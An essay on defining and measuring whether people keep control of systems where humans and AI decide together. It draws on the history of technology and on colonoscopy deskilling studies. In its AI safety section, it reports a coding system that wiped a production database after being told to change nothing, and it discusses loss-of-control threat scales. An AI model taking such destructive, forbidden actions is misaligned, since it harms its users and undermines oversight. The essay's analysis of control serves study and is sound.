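# Measuring who controls whom when people and AI systems decide together

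## What it means to control a decision

A mixed decision system is an arrangement in which people and software each contribute to the same stream of decisions. Such systems are now common. Someone opens a social media app and reads the posts a ranking program has put at the top of the feed. The reader appears to decide, since nobody makes her tap anything. When a delivery app offers a courier a job, with a fee and a few seconds to accept, the courier appears to decide, though the app selected which courier to ask. At an investment fund, a program sells a block of shares before anyone on the desk has seen the price move. The program appears to decide, within limits that people at the fund set months earlier.

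When people and AI systems decide together, whoever acts last may appear to be in control even if the decision serves someone else's aims. Measuring whether people still control such a system requires a definition of control that applies equally well to a person, a firm, a public and a machine.

### Setting and getting goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines a party as having control if it can set plausibly attainable goals, whose outcome is not a foregone conclusion, and can reliably achieve them. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of such states any of which would do. The sun rises every day as people wish, but nobody controls it, because it would rise anyway. A lottery winner gets what she wants, but she doesn't control the outcome, because she can't reliably win. In engineering, control means adjusting a system's input so that its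 output behaves as desired, and in an army it means a commander's authority over subordinates. Neither sense helps much with the reader on the bus, who has no such system to adjust and nobody to command.

Four requirements follow, and a delivery company, the example to which Chin and colleagues keep returning, shows all of them at work.

The company must be able to set goals and revise them. Suppose it wants parcels to arrive on time at a tolerable cost, and this morning's sub-goal is to send a truck along a particular road. If snow closes the road, the company must replace that sub-goal by choosing a different route or mode of transport, or by cancelling the delivery if every alternative costs more than it earns. A company that could not abandon its original plan would have lost some control, even if all its trucks worked.

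It also needs a working control loop, a repeated cycle of sensing, decision-making and intervention. The company collects barcode scans and truck positions, works out which deliveries are running late, and intervenes. Much of the intervention is indirect because drivers have their own goals. The company sets constraints and incentives, such as a bonus for reaching a target, and leaves the driving to them. If the position data arrive six hours late, the loop fails even if the planners are good.

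A system also needs what the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety, a range of responses large enough, fast enough and far-reaching enough to match the disturbances it faces. If one truck is off the road, another can take over its load, but the company can't make up for an earthquake that keeps most of its drivers at home. Chin and colleagues separate intrinsic variety, which is what a system could do, from effective variety, which is what it will actually do given how its owners have configured it. A company with fifty spare vans and a rule against using them has high intrinsic variety but low effective variety.

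The remaining requirement is goal alignment. The driver's goals must fit the company's, but only where they affect his work. Suppose the company pays a bonus for each delivery and counts a delivery whenever the driver scans a barcode at the right address. A dishonest driver can scan the code and keep the parcel, and the company's figures will still look excellent. This kind of failure is especially awkward in a mixed decision system, because managers would use the faulty figures to check whether they are in control.

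These requirements conflict. More discretion increases both drivers' ability to cope with surprises and their room to pursue other goals. Stricter rules reduce both, so a firm that controls its small goals more tightly can lose control of its larger ones.

The definition is a weak basis for measurement because it can count people as in control when they have only learned to want what the system provides. Chin and colleagues let the goal-setter and the context determine what counts as "plausible" and "reliable", which is reasonable for a teacher or a political party, whose aims are hard to quantify. But under this definition, a courier who once wanted regular hours and now wants only to keep his acceptance score above the app's threshold has kept control. The political theorist Langdon Winner calls this adjustment of ends to the available means "reverse adaptation". Counting how often people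 achieve their goals will miss it, so measuring control requires finding out where those goals came from.

### Whose control, and at what level

Chin and colleagues state as a general rule that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. If a delivery driver steals the truck and everything in it, he is in control because he set a goal and achieved it. The company is not in control, at least of the timely delivery of those goods. To say who is in control here, we have to name the party and the goal.

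In their notation, *f(g, s)* equals "yes" when *g* is a plausible goal and *s* is a system that can reliably reach it. A party controls *g* if *f(g, s)* = "yes" for some system *s* available to it. Control of one goal does not imply control of another, even when one is a sub-goal of the other. For example, a company can control delivery times without controlling how its driver takes a corner.

Goals range from ideals through strategic and tactical goals down to operational ones, and a loss at one level may or may not spread upwards. The *Titanic* would have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, and the crew would have lost only those compartments. The iceberg opened five, and the ship sank. The captain lost his ship and his life, while some passengers lost their luggage and arrived late but still reached America. The same decision can also fall at different levels for different parties.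 Hiring one driver is an operational matter for the company and perhaps a strategic one for the driver.

A user of a social media feed can lose control while its owner keeps it. Chin and colleagues treat a person, like any other system, as having a sensing function, and treat the recommender system (the software that selects and ranks posts for each user) as a filter in front of it. Suppose a voter wants a fair picture of the candidates, but the filter favours whatever keeps people scrolling. She keeps operational control, since she can still mute an account or close the app. At the higher level of voting in her own interest, however, she relies on a sample of posts selected to serve someone else's goal. She may not notice, because the filter has impaired the sensing she would need to detect the problem. The owner, meanwhile, wants people to spend time in the app, and achieves this by measuring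 that time and adjusting the ranking. The claim that the voter has *lost* control needs a baseline as well as a party and a goal, because loss is a fall from an earlier level and newspapers also filtered what voters saw.

People who write about technology out of control often take one party's point of view without saying so. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, an essay on rival meanings of the phrase, observes that Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, liked to illustrate the danger with the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom will not stop working. That story takes the designer's point of view. The essay also describes Jessica, a composite teenager. Intruders have turned her hand-me-down laptop into a listening device. She cannot afford commercial security software and has no time to learn the free kind, and the field of computer security grew up around the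 needs of armies and large organisations. Jessica has lost control of her own bedroom, even though no technology has escaped its designer's control.

A party can lose control without any other party, human or machine, gaining it. Chin and colleagues cite two booksellers on Amazon whose repricing programs reacted to each other until one book was priced at more than $23 million, which ruled out any sale. Both sellers lost control of the price, Amazon's marketplace failed at its purpose, and the programs gained nothing. Loss of control is therefore a partial or complete loss of a named party's ability to set or achieve its goals.

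### Influence, power, oversight and autonomy

Several neighbouring words often stand in for control, and each can be present without it.

A party has influence if its behaviour changes the outcome in any direction. The reader on the bus influences her feed every time she pauses over a post, even though she may dislike the feed that results.

Power, meaning a stock of resources or a capacity to make others act, is closer to control, but a person can have either one without the other. A commander with ample troops and guns in the wrong place has power but is about to lose the battle. Someone who spends her evening exactly as she planned controls how she spends it without needing power over anybody.

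Oversight means watching a system and having the authority to intervene. In May 2026, on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, a Starbucks promotion in South Korea used a slogan that many people read as mockery of the country's democracy movement. A generative AI tool had reportedly written it. The company had extensive oversight on paper. According to the press accounts that Chin and colleagues collect, seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, but some signed off without opening the attachments, and the slogan was added later without going back for approval.

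Giving something autonomy, the capacity to act without direction from moment to moment, can increase a person's control, although autonomy is the word most often taken to mean control's opposite. A shepherd's dog has a lot of autonomy, for example, and the shepherd controls the flock because of the dog. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci describes a similar "control paradox", in which a party gives up control at a lower level to have more at a higher one. That a program acts on its own is therefore weak evidence that its owner has lost control. It may be stronger evidence that people who never chose to delegate, such as the courier, have lost control.

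### Loss of control in AI safety

Research on AI safety uses "loss of control" in a narrower sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control" with no clear way to regain control, almost the same wording as in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The 2026 report traces the risk to AI systems' capabilities, their propensity to use those capabilities against human intentions, and the environment in which people deploy them, including the permissions people grant them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control less strictly, as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

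The two definitions differ widely. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) mentions a coding system that wiped a production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. This was loss of control on a literal reading of the Code, because the user could not reliably direct the system, but not under the international report's definition, because regaining control was simple.

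Stix and colleagues propose a scale for classifying loss of control. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions, and kept the 12 that were detailed enough to estimate economic damage. They rated each scenario by severity (how many people it harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). "Deviation" covers events that do less than about $1.4 billion of damage, a threshold adapted from an American national risk assessment. The wiped database belongs here, and they prefer not to call it loss of control. "Bounded" loss of control does grave harm that is costly but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control does maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction. They classed eight of the 12 scenarios as bounded and four as strict.

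Stix and colleagues use the same dollar estimate of a scenario's damage for both severity and persistence, though they concede that the two need not match in every case. The score on each axis is 100 × log₁₀(damage) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴), which puts the $1.4 billion threshold at 62 and a loss of $550 trillion at 100. Every scenario therefore sits on the chart's diagonal, and the second axis adds no information. Their definition of persistence also covers only stopping harm that is already under way, not repairing the damage afterward.

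As Chin and colleagues complain, this literature rarely defines the control that people are supposed to be losing. A scale of damage cannot fill the gap, because an owner can do great harm on purpose with a system they fully control, and a thermostat that breaks on a mild day hurts nobody. The word "anyone's" causes a different difficulty. A feed that one company steers well is not outside of anyone's control, even if its users can no longer get what they want from it. Stix and colleagues also set aside human disempowerment, including the slow loss that Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) call gradual disempowerment, because they consider it too uncertain for their method. These definitions suit the emergencies their writers had in mind, but they are almost useless for a dispatch app.

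### Whether anyone controls a social system

A more radical objection is that nobody controls such arrangements or ever did. Steven Watson and Erik Brezovec (2025) develop it from the work of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that social systems such as politics or the economy are autopoietic, meaning that they continually reproduce themselves out of their own operations. On this view, an outsider can disturb such a system but cannot dictate its response, which depends on the system's internal logic. Watson and Brezovec call control a collapsing "fantasy" and argue that the most anyone can practise is "attunement", which means observing how a system works and intervening in ways it can absorb.

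Chin and colleagues reply that attunement, once described in detail, looks very much like control. It involves watching how a system behaves, shaping its conditions and nudging it, which is roughly what the delivery company does when it offers its drivers a bonus. They think the dispute is partly about framing, and add that without the word "control" we could no longer distinguish a party that can steer a system towards its goals from one that cannot.

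The reply seems right, but it does not show that anyone steers a given system *reliably*, which has to be checked case by case. If a regulator's interventions achieve what it wanted no more often than doing nothing would have, then Watson and Brezovec are right about that regulator.

In *Politische Steuerung*, an answer to Luhmann, Mayntz and Scharpf (2005) accept that national governments can steer their economies less precisely than they could some decades earlier. They attribute this mainly to political decisions that allowed and encouraged the economy to outgrow national borders, rather than to the economy being a self-enclosed system. If so, a party can give up control through its own decisions, and its inability to steer today does not prove that steering was always impossible.

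### Three criteria

Goals are hard to observe, and people revise them to suit what is on offer, so it is easier to test for conditions that control depends on. Three such conditions come from the theories of autonomous technology and technological momentum associated with Winner and the historian Thomas Hughes. The first is reversibility, or how far people can restore the earlier state after withdrawing the system, counting how much of it comes back, how fast and at what cost. The second is goal-setting ability, or how far a party can change what the system pursues, whether or not it has the formal right to. The third is the availability of alternatives, or how far a party can get what it wants without the system, by leaving either alone or together with everyone else.

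## Autonomous technology and technological momentum

People began to worry about reversibility, goal-setting and alternatives in an older argument about whether they direct their technology or adjust to it. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul took the bleakest position. In *The Technological Society*, first published in 1954, he used "technique" to mean any method that people adopt because it is the most efficient available, whether in a factory, an office or an election campaign.

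Ellul argued that people once chose their methods to serve ends such as happiness or justice. In his view, they still name those ends but treat them as settled, and they put their effort into finding better methods. They compare methods by efficiency, and that comparison has only one right answer. Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) quotes Ellul's description of the person making the comparison as "a device for recording effects and results obtained by various techniques". Ellul adds that a machine could do the same job. He expected the pursuit of efficiency to link separate techniques too. He wrote that electricity networks might stay independent for a while, but not once independence became expensive, because every engineer would want to join them.

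Ellul believed that technology as a whole had a character of its own that nobody had given it, though he did not credit machines with intentions. In *The Technological System* (1980), he wrote that technology "tends, blindly" to replace the natural environment. Winner borrows a great deal from Ellul but does not accept that technology has such a character. He suggests that talk of autonomous technology stands in for processes that people live with and cannot yet explain, much as a sceptic might say talk of the soul does. He spends much of his book trying to explain those processes.

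### Winner's four processes

In the 1960s the Skolt Sámi of northern Finland began to herd reindeer by snowmobile instead of by dogsled and ski. Winner takes the case from a study by Pertti Pelto. The herders had a good reason to buy the machines, which let them do the annual roundup in a single operation, but nobody decided on the changes that followed. The herders stopped spending the winter close to their animals, and tame reindeer went wild. The herds shrank, possibly because being chased put too much strain on pregnant females. Families who could not afford a snowmobile and its upkeep sold their stock, and a highly equal society very quickly became an unequal one.

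Winner calls this **technological drift** when it happens across a whole society. Many innovations, each adopted for a narrow purpose, together produce results that nobody chose. People could have foreseen some of those results, such as rising noise in cities, but did nothing to limit them. American children had been watching television for almost thirty years before social scientists treated its effects on them as a serious question. Democracies have trouble dealing with drift because people organise to defend an interest only once they notice a threat to it, and by then they may be able to do little except ask for compensation.

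Winner's **technological imperative** is the idea that people must change their surroundings to use a technology at all. He describes technologies as "structures whose conditions of operation demand the restructuring of their environments". A car is useless without factories, repair shops, fuel and roads, and each of those needs its own equipment and staff. Anyone who chooses a technology as the means to an end must also supply "the entire set of means to the means". Winner thinks this requirement acquires moral force. Once a society runs its homes on electricity, a person who objects to the next power station looks stupid or malicious. But it is easy to forget that people must build the power station only if they still want what electricity provides and have no other good way to get it.

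**Reverse adaptation**, the fitting of ends to means, is the process that matters most for measuring control. Winner's plainest example is the College Board's entrance examinations for American universities. Computers scored them from pencil marks on a sheet, so the exams did not measure writing. Teachers and pupils prepared for what the exams did measure. As a result, a test of what pupils had learned began to determine what they ought to learn. An official of the testing organisation reported teachers' warnings that schools would stop valuing writing unless the Board tested it.

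Large organisations adapt in the same direction. After the Moon landings, NASA had a huge staff and no comparable task. It proposed a space shuttle, missions to Mars and colonies in space, and by Winner's account the underlying argument was always that the team must not break up. American power companies spent millions advertising appliances that used a lot of electricity while they warned the public of an energy crisis. Winner grants that someone who wants an automatic garage door really does want it, but he objects that the want does not arise independently of the supplier. He answers the objection that people have always wanted some variant of what was on offer by arguing that firms now stimulate wants far more deliberately than before. That may be true, but he offers no measure of it, and without one it is hard to distinguish reverse adaptation from ordinary learning.

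Winner's last process is the **loss of agency** through complexity. On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered a general mobilisation. Later that day he heard that Britain might keep France neutral, and he told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to halt the advance in the west. Moltke replied that it could not be done. The Kaiser had formal authority over the mobilisation but understood only how to start it. Just one of the forty army corps needed 6,010 railway cars in 140 trains, plus another 140 trains for its supplies, and the timetable had taken a year to prepare.

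Winner takes the story from the historian Barbara Tuchman and reports that she cited evidence that the Germans could have halted the plan. If so, the order failed because the Kaiser did not know enough to contradict Moltke. A party can lose control of an arrangement while it is still reversible, if someone else holds the knowledge needed to reverse it.

Ellul expected autonomous technology to end in a single technical state, run by the experts who could coordinate everything. Winner instead expects many powerful systems, because organisations that protect their own missions would resist a central planner as they resist everyone else. He therefore asks what governs as well as who governs. He says the theory could be tested, for instance by finding out how much of the American federal budget serves goals that society chose and how much serves the requirements of existing systems, but he did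 not test it. His cases are vivid, but he picked them to illustrate the theory, and he says the patterns are not universal.

### Hughes and the momentum of electric power

In *Networks of Power* (1983), the historian Thomas Hughes compares how cities such as London, Berlin and Chicago built their electricity supply systems between 1880 and 1930. He found that large systems tend to keep growing in the direction they have already taken, a tendency he called technological momentum.

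The essay *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* lists the sources of the system's momentum. Engineers have learned one way of approaching the field's problems. Factories exist to make the system's machines and parts, and investors have put their fortunes into it. The work of companies, government agencies, professional societies and universities has also grown up with the system.

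The career of Elmer Sperry, who invented a gyrocompass for iron-hulled ships, shows the mechanism. As Hughes recounts in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (1991), Sperry seldom found an established manufacturer willing to drop a product line in which it had invested skill, knowledge and capital, so he often had to create a business as well as a device. The manufacturers were probably behaving sensibly, since each would have had to write off working machines and retrain skilled workers. An entire industry can keep making the same products in this way while every firm in it makes reasonable decisions.

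A young system has little momentum. In the 1880s engineers could build electricity supply around direct current, as Thomas Edison did, or around alternating current, which the industry eventually adopted. Both had technical problems that research might have solved. The outcome depended on finance, the press and the outlook of engineering schools as well as on physics. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* (Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, 2018) summarises Hughes's sequence as five partly overlapping phases: invention, transfer to new places, growth, momentum and a distinctive local style. In Hughes's view, only a shock on the scale of a war can change a system's course by the later phases.

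Hughes nevertheless rejected technological determinism, the belief that technology ultimately causes social change, and some of his best evidence came from London. Early in the twentieth century, Chicago had a single, cheap electricity system with several large power stations. Greater London had 65 electrical utilities, 70 generating stations and 49 types of supply system, running at ten different frequencies. A Londoner might use different kinds of electricity to make toast, light the office and read at home.

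From 1882, Parliament passed a series of laws that kept electricity supply within the boundaries of local government. Electrical engineers protested against these "arbitrary boundaries, mostly of medieval ecclesiastical origin". The boundaries kept electricity costs high and use low in London, even though British physics was excellent and the small stations were well designed.

Ellul said this situation could not last. Independence was plainly expensive, and the engineers did demand interconnection, but the patchwork survived for decades because the British valued their local governments. Parliament legislated for a national grid in 1926, which Ellul could cite in his defense, but a law of technique that politicians can suspend for forty years is a weak one. His prediction also has no date, so no evidence can count against it.

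Hughes held that people shape systems and are constrained by them, and that the balance shifts as a system ages. In the American Heritage interview *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, he objected to treating technology as something "out there" that does things to people, and preferred to call it something people have done. He also said that it "has a tremendous momentum". The remarks are consistent, since the people who built a system are often not the people who have to live with it. Hughes called this the burden of technological history. His example was the big American car, designed when energy was cheap and still on the road after energy prices rose.

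A claim about momentum, like any claim about control, must specify whose control it concerns. Sovacool and colleagues note that managers add to a mature system's inertia by resisting rival technologies. A system that a customer or regulator finds impossible to change may therefore be developing exactly as its managers want.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, framed the same observation as a problem for regulators. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The snowmobile fits his description well. Before anyone in Sevettijärvi owned one, the Skolts could easily have refused it, but they had no reason to. By the time they did,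 the tame herds on which the old method depended were gone.

The dilemma arises only if a technology's effects are hard to predict early on and the technology is hard to change once it matures. Otherwise, a regulator could act at the start or wait and see. Many American writers in Winner's day hoped better forecasting would solve the problem, but Winner doubted that more data would be enough. Collingridge expected forecasts to be wrong often, so he advised choosing technologies that people can correct later, and keeping them correctable. His advice implies that reversibility is worth measuring before anyone has found a harm, when it is easiest to protect but few people will see the need.

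### Bicycles, coal and streetcars

Sociologists and historians who study the social construction of technology object that theories of this kind overstate the influence of machines, and argue that social groups settle what a technology will be. Hughes retells an example from Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker. In the late nineteenth century, sports cyclists, touring cyclists, women and elderly men all wanted different things from a bicycle, and different makers built different machines. Nobody at the time could tell which designs would survive. The result depended on the relative strength of the groups, and there was no single best bicycle for engineers to discover.

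Hughes could accept most of this. According to the review *Does Technology Drive History?*, he thought determinists and social constructivists were each partly right, and he offered momentum as a middle position. The bicycle was a young technology, and he too expected young technologies to be shaped mostly by society.

One part of the objection still stands after this reply. If technology is congealed social interests, as Pinch and Bijker hold, then there are people behind every system that "resists" change, and a theory that stops at the system doesn't hold them responsible. Winner is open to this criticism because, although he explains that by "system" he means machines and people together, he then writes for pages about systems that seek missions and discover crises. Only people, such as a space agency's administrators and contractors, can want a shuttle, and a study of control has to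 find out which of them got their way.

Sovacool and colleagues argue that Hughes's sequence stops too early, because people later reconfigure mature systems, fight over them and sometimes abandon them.

British coal declined despite having the mines, transport networks, power stations and large workforce that should give a system momentum. After the London smog of 1952 killed thousands of people, Parliament passed the Clean Air Acts. Households switched to other fuels, the Thatcher government turned against the industry, and the privatised electricity companies moved to gas. Coal output fell from 44 million tons in 1995 to nine million in 2015. The share of overland goods carried by French railways also fell, from more than 70 per cent in the 1920s to less than 40 per cent by the 1970s. American streetcars ran in almost every town of more than 10,000 people by the First World War, but some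 companies lost half their riders after unlicensed taxis appeared around 1914.

The outcome in South Africa was still open when Sovacool and colleagues wrote. The state monopoly Eskom controlled almost all of the electricity supply. Under a programme that began in 2011, the government procured more than 5,000 megawatts of capacity from 77 independent projects, and the prices bid for solar and onshore wind power more than halved in three years. Eskom responded by delaying the contracts to buy the projects' electricity.

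These cases refute the claim that mature systems are permanent, which Ellul came close to making and Hughes did not. British coal is also evidence against a strong version of reverse adaptation, since people came to want clean air enough to give up the fuel they had. The cases are still consistent with the weaker claim that momentum makes mature systems harder to change. Coal's decline lasted from the 1930s to the 2010s, and in each of the three declines people moved mainly to other large systems, gas and the motor vehicle, which acquired momentum of their own. A French town that lost its branch line did not get back the transport it had before the railway. Sovacool and colleagues also chose their cases to illustrate phases, so we can't infer from them how often mature systems decline, or how much harder they are to change than young ones.

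This defence can explain any outcome, because it attributes persistence to momentum and decline to a shock that overcame it. People's beliefs about technology make the evidence even harder to interpret. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who point out that even if technology does not drive history, it matters that powerful people think it does. A manager who believes that a system is irreversible will not try to reverse it, so a history without reversals may show only that nobody tried.

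### Three predictions

Winner ends with some rules for building technology, though he partly dismisses them as utopian. Designers should keep systems flexible, so they do not leave a "permanent, rigid, and irreversible imprint" on people's lives. The people who will live with a system should take part in planning and controlling it. The more dependent a technology makes people, the worse it is. These rules are close to the three criteria, phrased as advice.

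He also proposes a method of investigation called "epistemological Luddism", which is the closest the book comes to an experiment. People would agree to disconnect a technology for a time, then study what they missed, what they could no longer do and whether they wanted the technology back.

If Hughes is right about momentum, **reversibility falls with age**. The longer people have used a mixed decision system, and the more staff, money and institutions have gathered around it, the less of the earlier state they could restore after withdrawing it, and the more time and money the work would take. A fair test compares similar systems of different ages, because a big firm's system may cost more to undo than a small firm's at any age. Suppose two similar courier companies withdrew their dispatch software, one after a year and the other after ten. If both had human dispatchers working as well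 as they did before the software within the same few weeks, and at the same cost per courier, that would count against the prediction. The same result across many such pairs would refute it for dispatch software. A company that keeps its software because it works well is not evidence for or against the prediction.

The prediction could easily fail. Hughes studied generators and transmission lines, which are much harder to remove than a program. Much of the momentum would have to come from how people have adapted to the program. For example, dispatchers may have left the trade, or customers may now expect delivery within the hour.

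Reverse adaptation implies that after people adopt a system, **their goals drift towards what it measures or does well**. It also implies that when a goal conflicts with the system, people give up the goal more often than they change the system. A test needs a record of people's goals from before adoption and a comparison group, since American schools might have neglected writing even without multiple-choice examinations. The prediction fails if users' goals stay the same, if they shift no more than those of similar people without the system, or if users regularly get the system changed to suit them.

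Even a confirmed drift would not prove a loss of control, because a person who tries something new and comes to like it may just have learned something. Winner's disconnection would help distinguish learning from a loss of control. If couriers stop caring about their acceptance scores as soon as they have another way to find work, the app was probably what made them care.

The technological imperative implies that **alternatives disappear as a system spreads**. People build what the system needs, and money, space and skill leave the older ways of doing the same job. Someone who refuses the system should therefore find fewer substitutes, or worse and more expensive ones, as more of her neighbours adopt it. French railway lines closed while the motorway network grew, which fits this prediction. The loss matters because operators can mistreat people who have nowhere else to go. Sovacool and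 colleagues describe how British utilities, once their networks had expanded, gradually withdrew from unprofitable areas and imposed high deposits and prepayment meters on their poorest customers.

An investigator could refute this prediction by showing that places where nearly everyone uses the system have as many substitutes, at about the same price and quality, as similar places where few people use it. The substitutes must provide what people wanted before the system arrived. Otherwise the investigator will count substitutes that people accept only because their goals have changed.

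## Reversibility: can the arrangement be undone?

A courier company that wants to stop using its dispatch software needs the right to switch it off, which depends on its contract with the supplier. It also needs the practical ability, meaning that somebody knows how to do it and that parcels will still move the next morning. If the company wants its old way of working back, its dispatchers, couriers and customers must also return to roughly what they did before.

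The right to stop an arrangement, the ability to stop it, and the ability to restore what came before can each exist without the others, though people often treat an off switch as proof of all three. Kaiser Wilhelm had the right to halt his mobilisation but did not know how. A hacker who knocks out a company's servers can stop the software but has no right to. The Skolt herders had the right to sell their snowmobiles and could have found buyers, but the sale would not have brought back the tame reindeer.

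An investigator can read the contract or the law to check whether people have the right to undo the arrangement, and hold a drill to check whether they are able to. It is harder to check whether undoing it would restore the earlier state.

### The residual effect

The residual effect is the share of a system's effect that remains after the system is switched off:

residual effect = (outcome after removal − outcome if never exposed) ÷ (outcome under exposure − outcome if never exposed)

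Suppose people who have never had a news app check the news 10 times a day, and people who have it check 30 times. After researchers remove the app, its former users still check 25 times a day, on other sites. The residual effect is (25 − 10) ÷ (30 − 10), or 0.75, so three quarters of the app's effect on their habits remains after its removal.

A value of 0 means that the earlier state has fully returned, and a value of 1 means that removal changed nothing. The value can exceed 1 if the effect keeps growing after removal, for instance because dispatchers continue to leave the trade. It is negative if people end up checking the news less than they would have without the app. If the system had almost no effect, the formula divides by a number close to zero and the result is meaningless. The value also depends on when it is measured. If after a year the former users are down to 12 checks a day,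 the residual effect has fallen to 0.1.

An experiment that only switches a system off cannot measure reversibility. Researchers usually recruit existing users, remove the system for a random half and compare the two halves. In the example, they would find 30 daily checks among people who kept the app and 25 among those who lost it, so they would learn that removing the app eliminates 5 checks. But they would not know whether those 5 checks were the app's whole effect. If people who never had the app check the news 25 times a day, the residual effect is 0. If they check 20 times, it is 0.5. A small change after removal could mean that the app has little effect, or that it has a large effect that lasts. In an experiment on the social network X, turning off the ranked feed barely changed users' political attitudes. On its own, that result would be ambiguous in the same way.

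Users' habits before they got the app can stand in for the missing group only if those habits would otherwise have stayed the same. A better design randomly assigns people to never get the system, to get it and keep it, or to get it and lose it, and measures everyone on the same date. This is easiest before the system spreads. Once nearly everyone has it, the few who held out are probably unusual, and their neighbours' use of the system has affected them.

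### Time, cost and retained competence

The time to reverse is the time from withdrawal until the residual effect falls below a level chosen in advance, such as 0.1. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* distinguishes effects that fade once people stop sustaining them from effects that people must work to undo. For example, customers who have come to expect delivery within the hour may get used to waiting again, but someone has to reopen a closed dispatch office.

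The cost to reverse is everything a party must spend or give up to reach that level by a given date, including the worse service in the meantime. A company can usually reverse faster by spending more, so a cost figure means little without a time figure. Assessors also have to state who pays, because a sum that a software supplier would hardly notice might ruin a small courier firm.

Retained competence is how well the people who would take over do the job without the system, divided by how well similar people who never had the system do it. An employer can estimate the numerator by turning the system off for a day, which can reveal lost skills before anyone needs to reverse the arrangement. The employer also needs enough people, since five excellent dispatchers can't replace software that does the work of fifty.

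### What happened to the endoscopists

Colonoscopy is well suited to studying lost competence because doctors can do the same examination with or without AI. The doctor, an endoscopist, searches the bowel for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The AI software, when used, marks suspicious spots on the screen. Performance is usually measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

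*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) is a retrospective study of four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software was then active on some days and off on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations after the change. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

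The doctors' unaided detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The drop persisted when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Measured against the doctors' own earlier rate, retained competence was about 0.79.

The study was observational, and other conditions changed during it. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that fatigue or haste alone might have caused doctors to find less. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*,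 adds that the study lacks withdrawal times, which show how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, and that differences between the two groups of patients probably remain.

Some of the study's own figures point the same way. In the later period the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations with AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the earlier period. The difference could be chance. If it is real, either the doctors' loss of skill outweighed the software's help or something else was lowering detection in all examinations. Much of the fall in detection without AI came from the five female doctors, whose combined rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell only from 25.2 to 22.4. Unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average anyway, and Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility for the centres that started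 highest.

Even a real decline might not be a loss of skill. Osmani doubted that doctors with some 27 years' experience could lose their skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. In a letter to the journal, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise less of what the tool does reliably and attend to other parts of the examination. This matters for reversibility because a doctor might recover a habit in a week but need months of retraining to recover a skill. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors called the study "hypothesis-generating".

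Later studies have not confirmed the decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before, 26.7 per cent during and 27.2 per cent after, differences small enough to be due to chance.

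The seven inexperienced doctors scored 31.9 per cent before AI use, 39.5 per cent during it and 36.3 per cent afterwards. The formula gives a residual effect of 0.58 if the first score stands in for doctors who were never exposed. Most of this apparent lasting learning reflects a change in who did the examinations. The three doctors with the highest initial scores did 41 per cent of the group's examinations in the first phase and 71 per cent in the last, which raised the average. When Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each examination, the odds of finding a polyp were 1.37 times the initial odds during AI use and 1.03 times afterwards. On a logarithmic scale, that makes the residual effect about 0.09, but the uncertainty is wide enough that performance could have fallen below its starting level or kept nearly the whole gain.

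Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish result differs because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and that the harm may fade after AI is removed. This explanation is plausible, but a Japanese study is evidence against it. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed doctors for three years at one hospital where half the rooms had AI. These doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, and their unaided detection rate did not decline, though three years of extra practice could have hidden a loss of skill.

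The choice of score is also disputed. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East point out that the Japanese doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. They suspect that the software draws attention to trivial growths. The Okumura team answers in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small, 31 cancers against 16, and that the patients probably differed in unrecorded ways. If Henry and East are right, a doctor's detection rate could hold steady while she got worse at finding the growths that matter.

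Together, the studies give weak evidence that experienced doctors lose skill and almost none that the loss lasts. None followed doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI from their first day. Such doctors have no earlier skill to recover, so a hospital would have to compare them with trainees who learned without AI.

### Paying to keep a choice open

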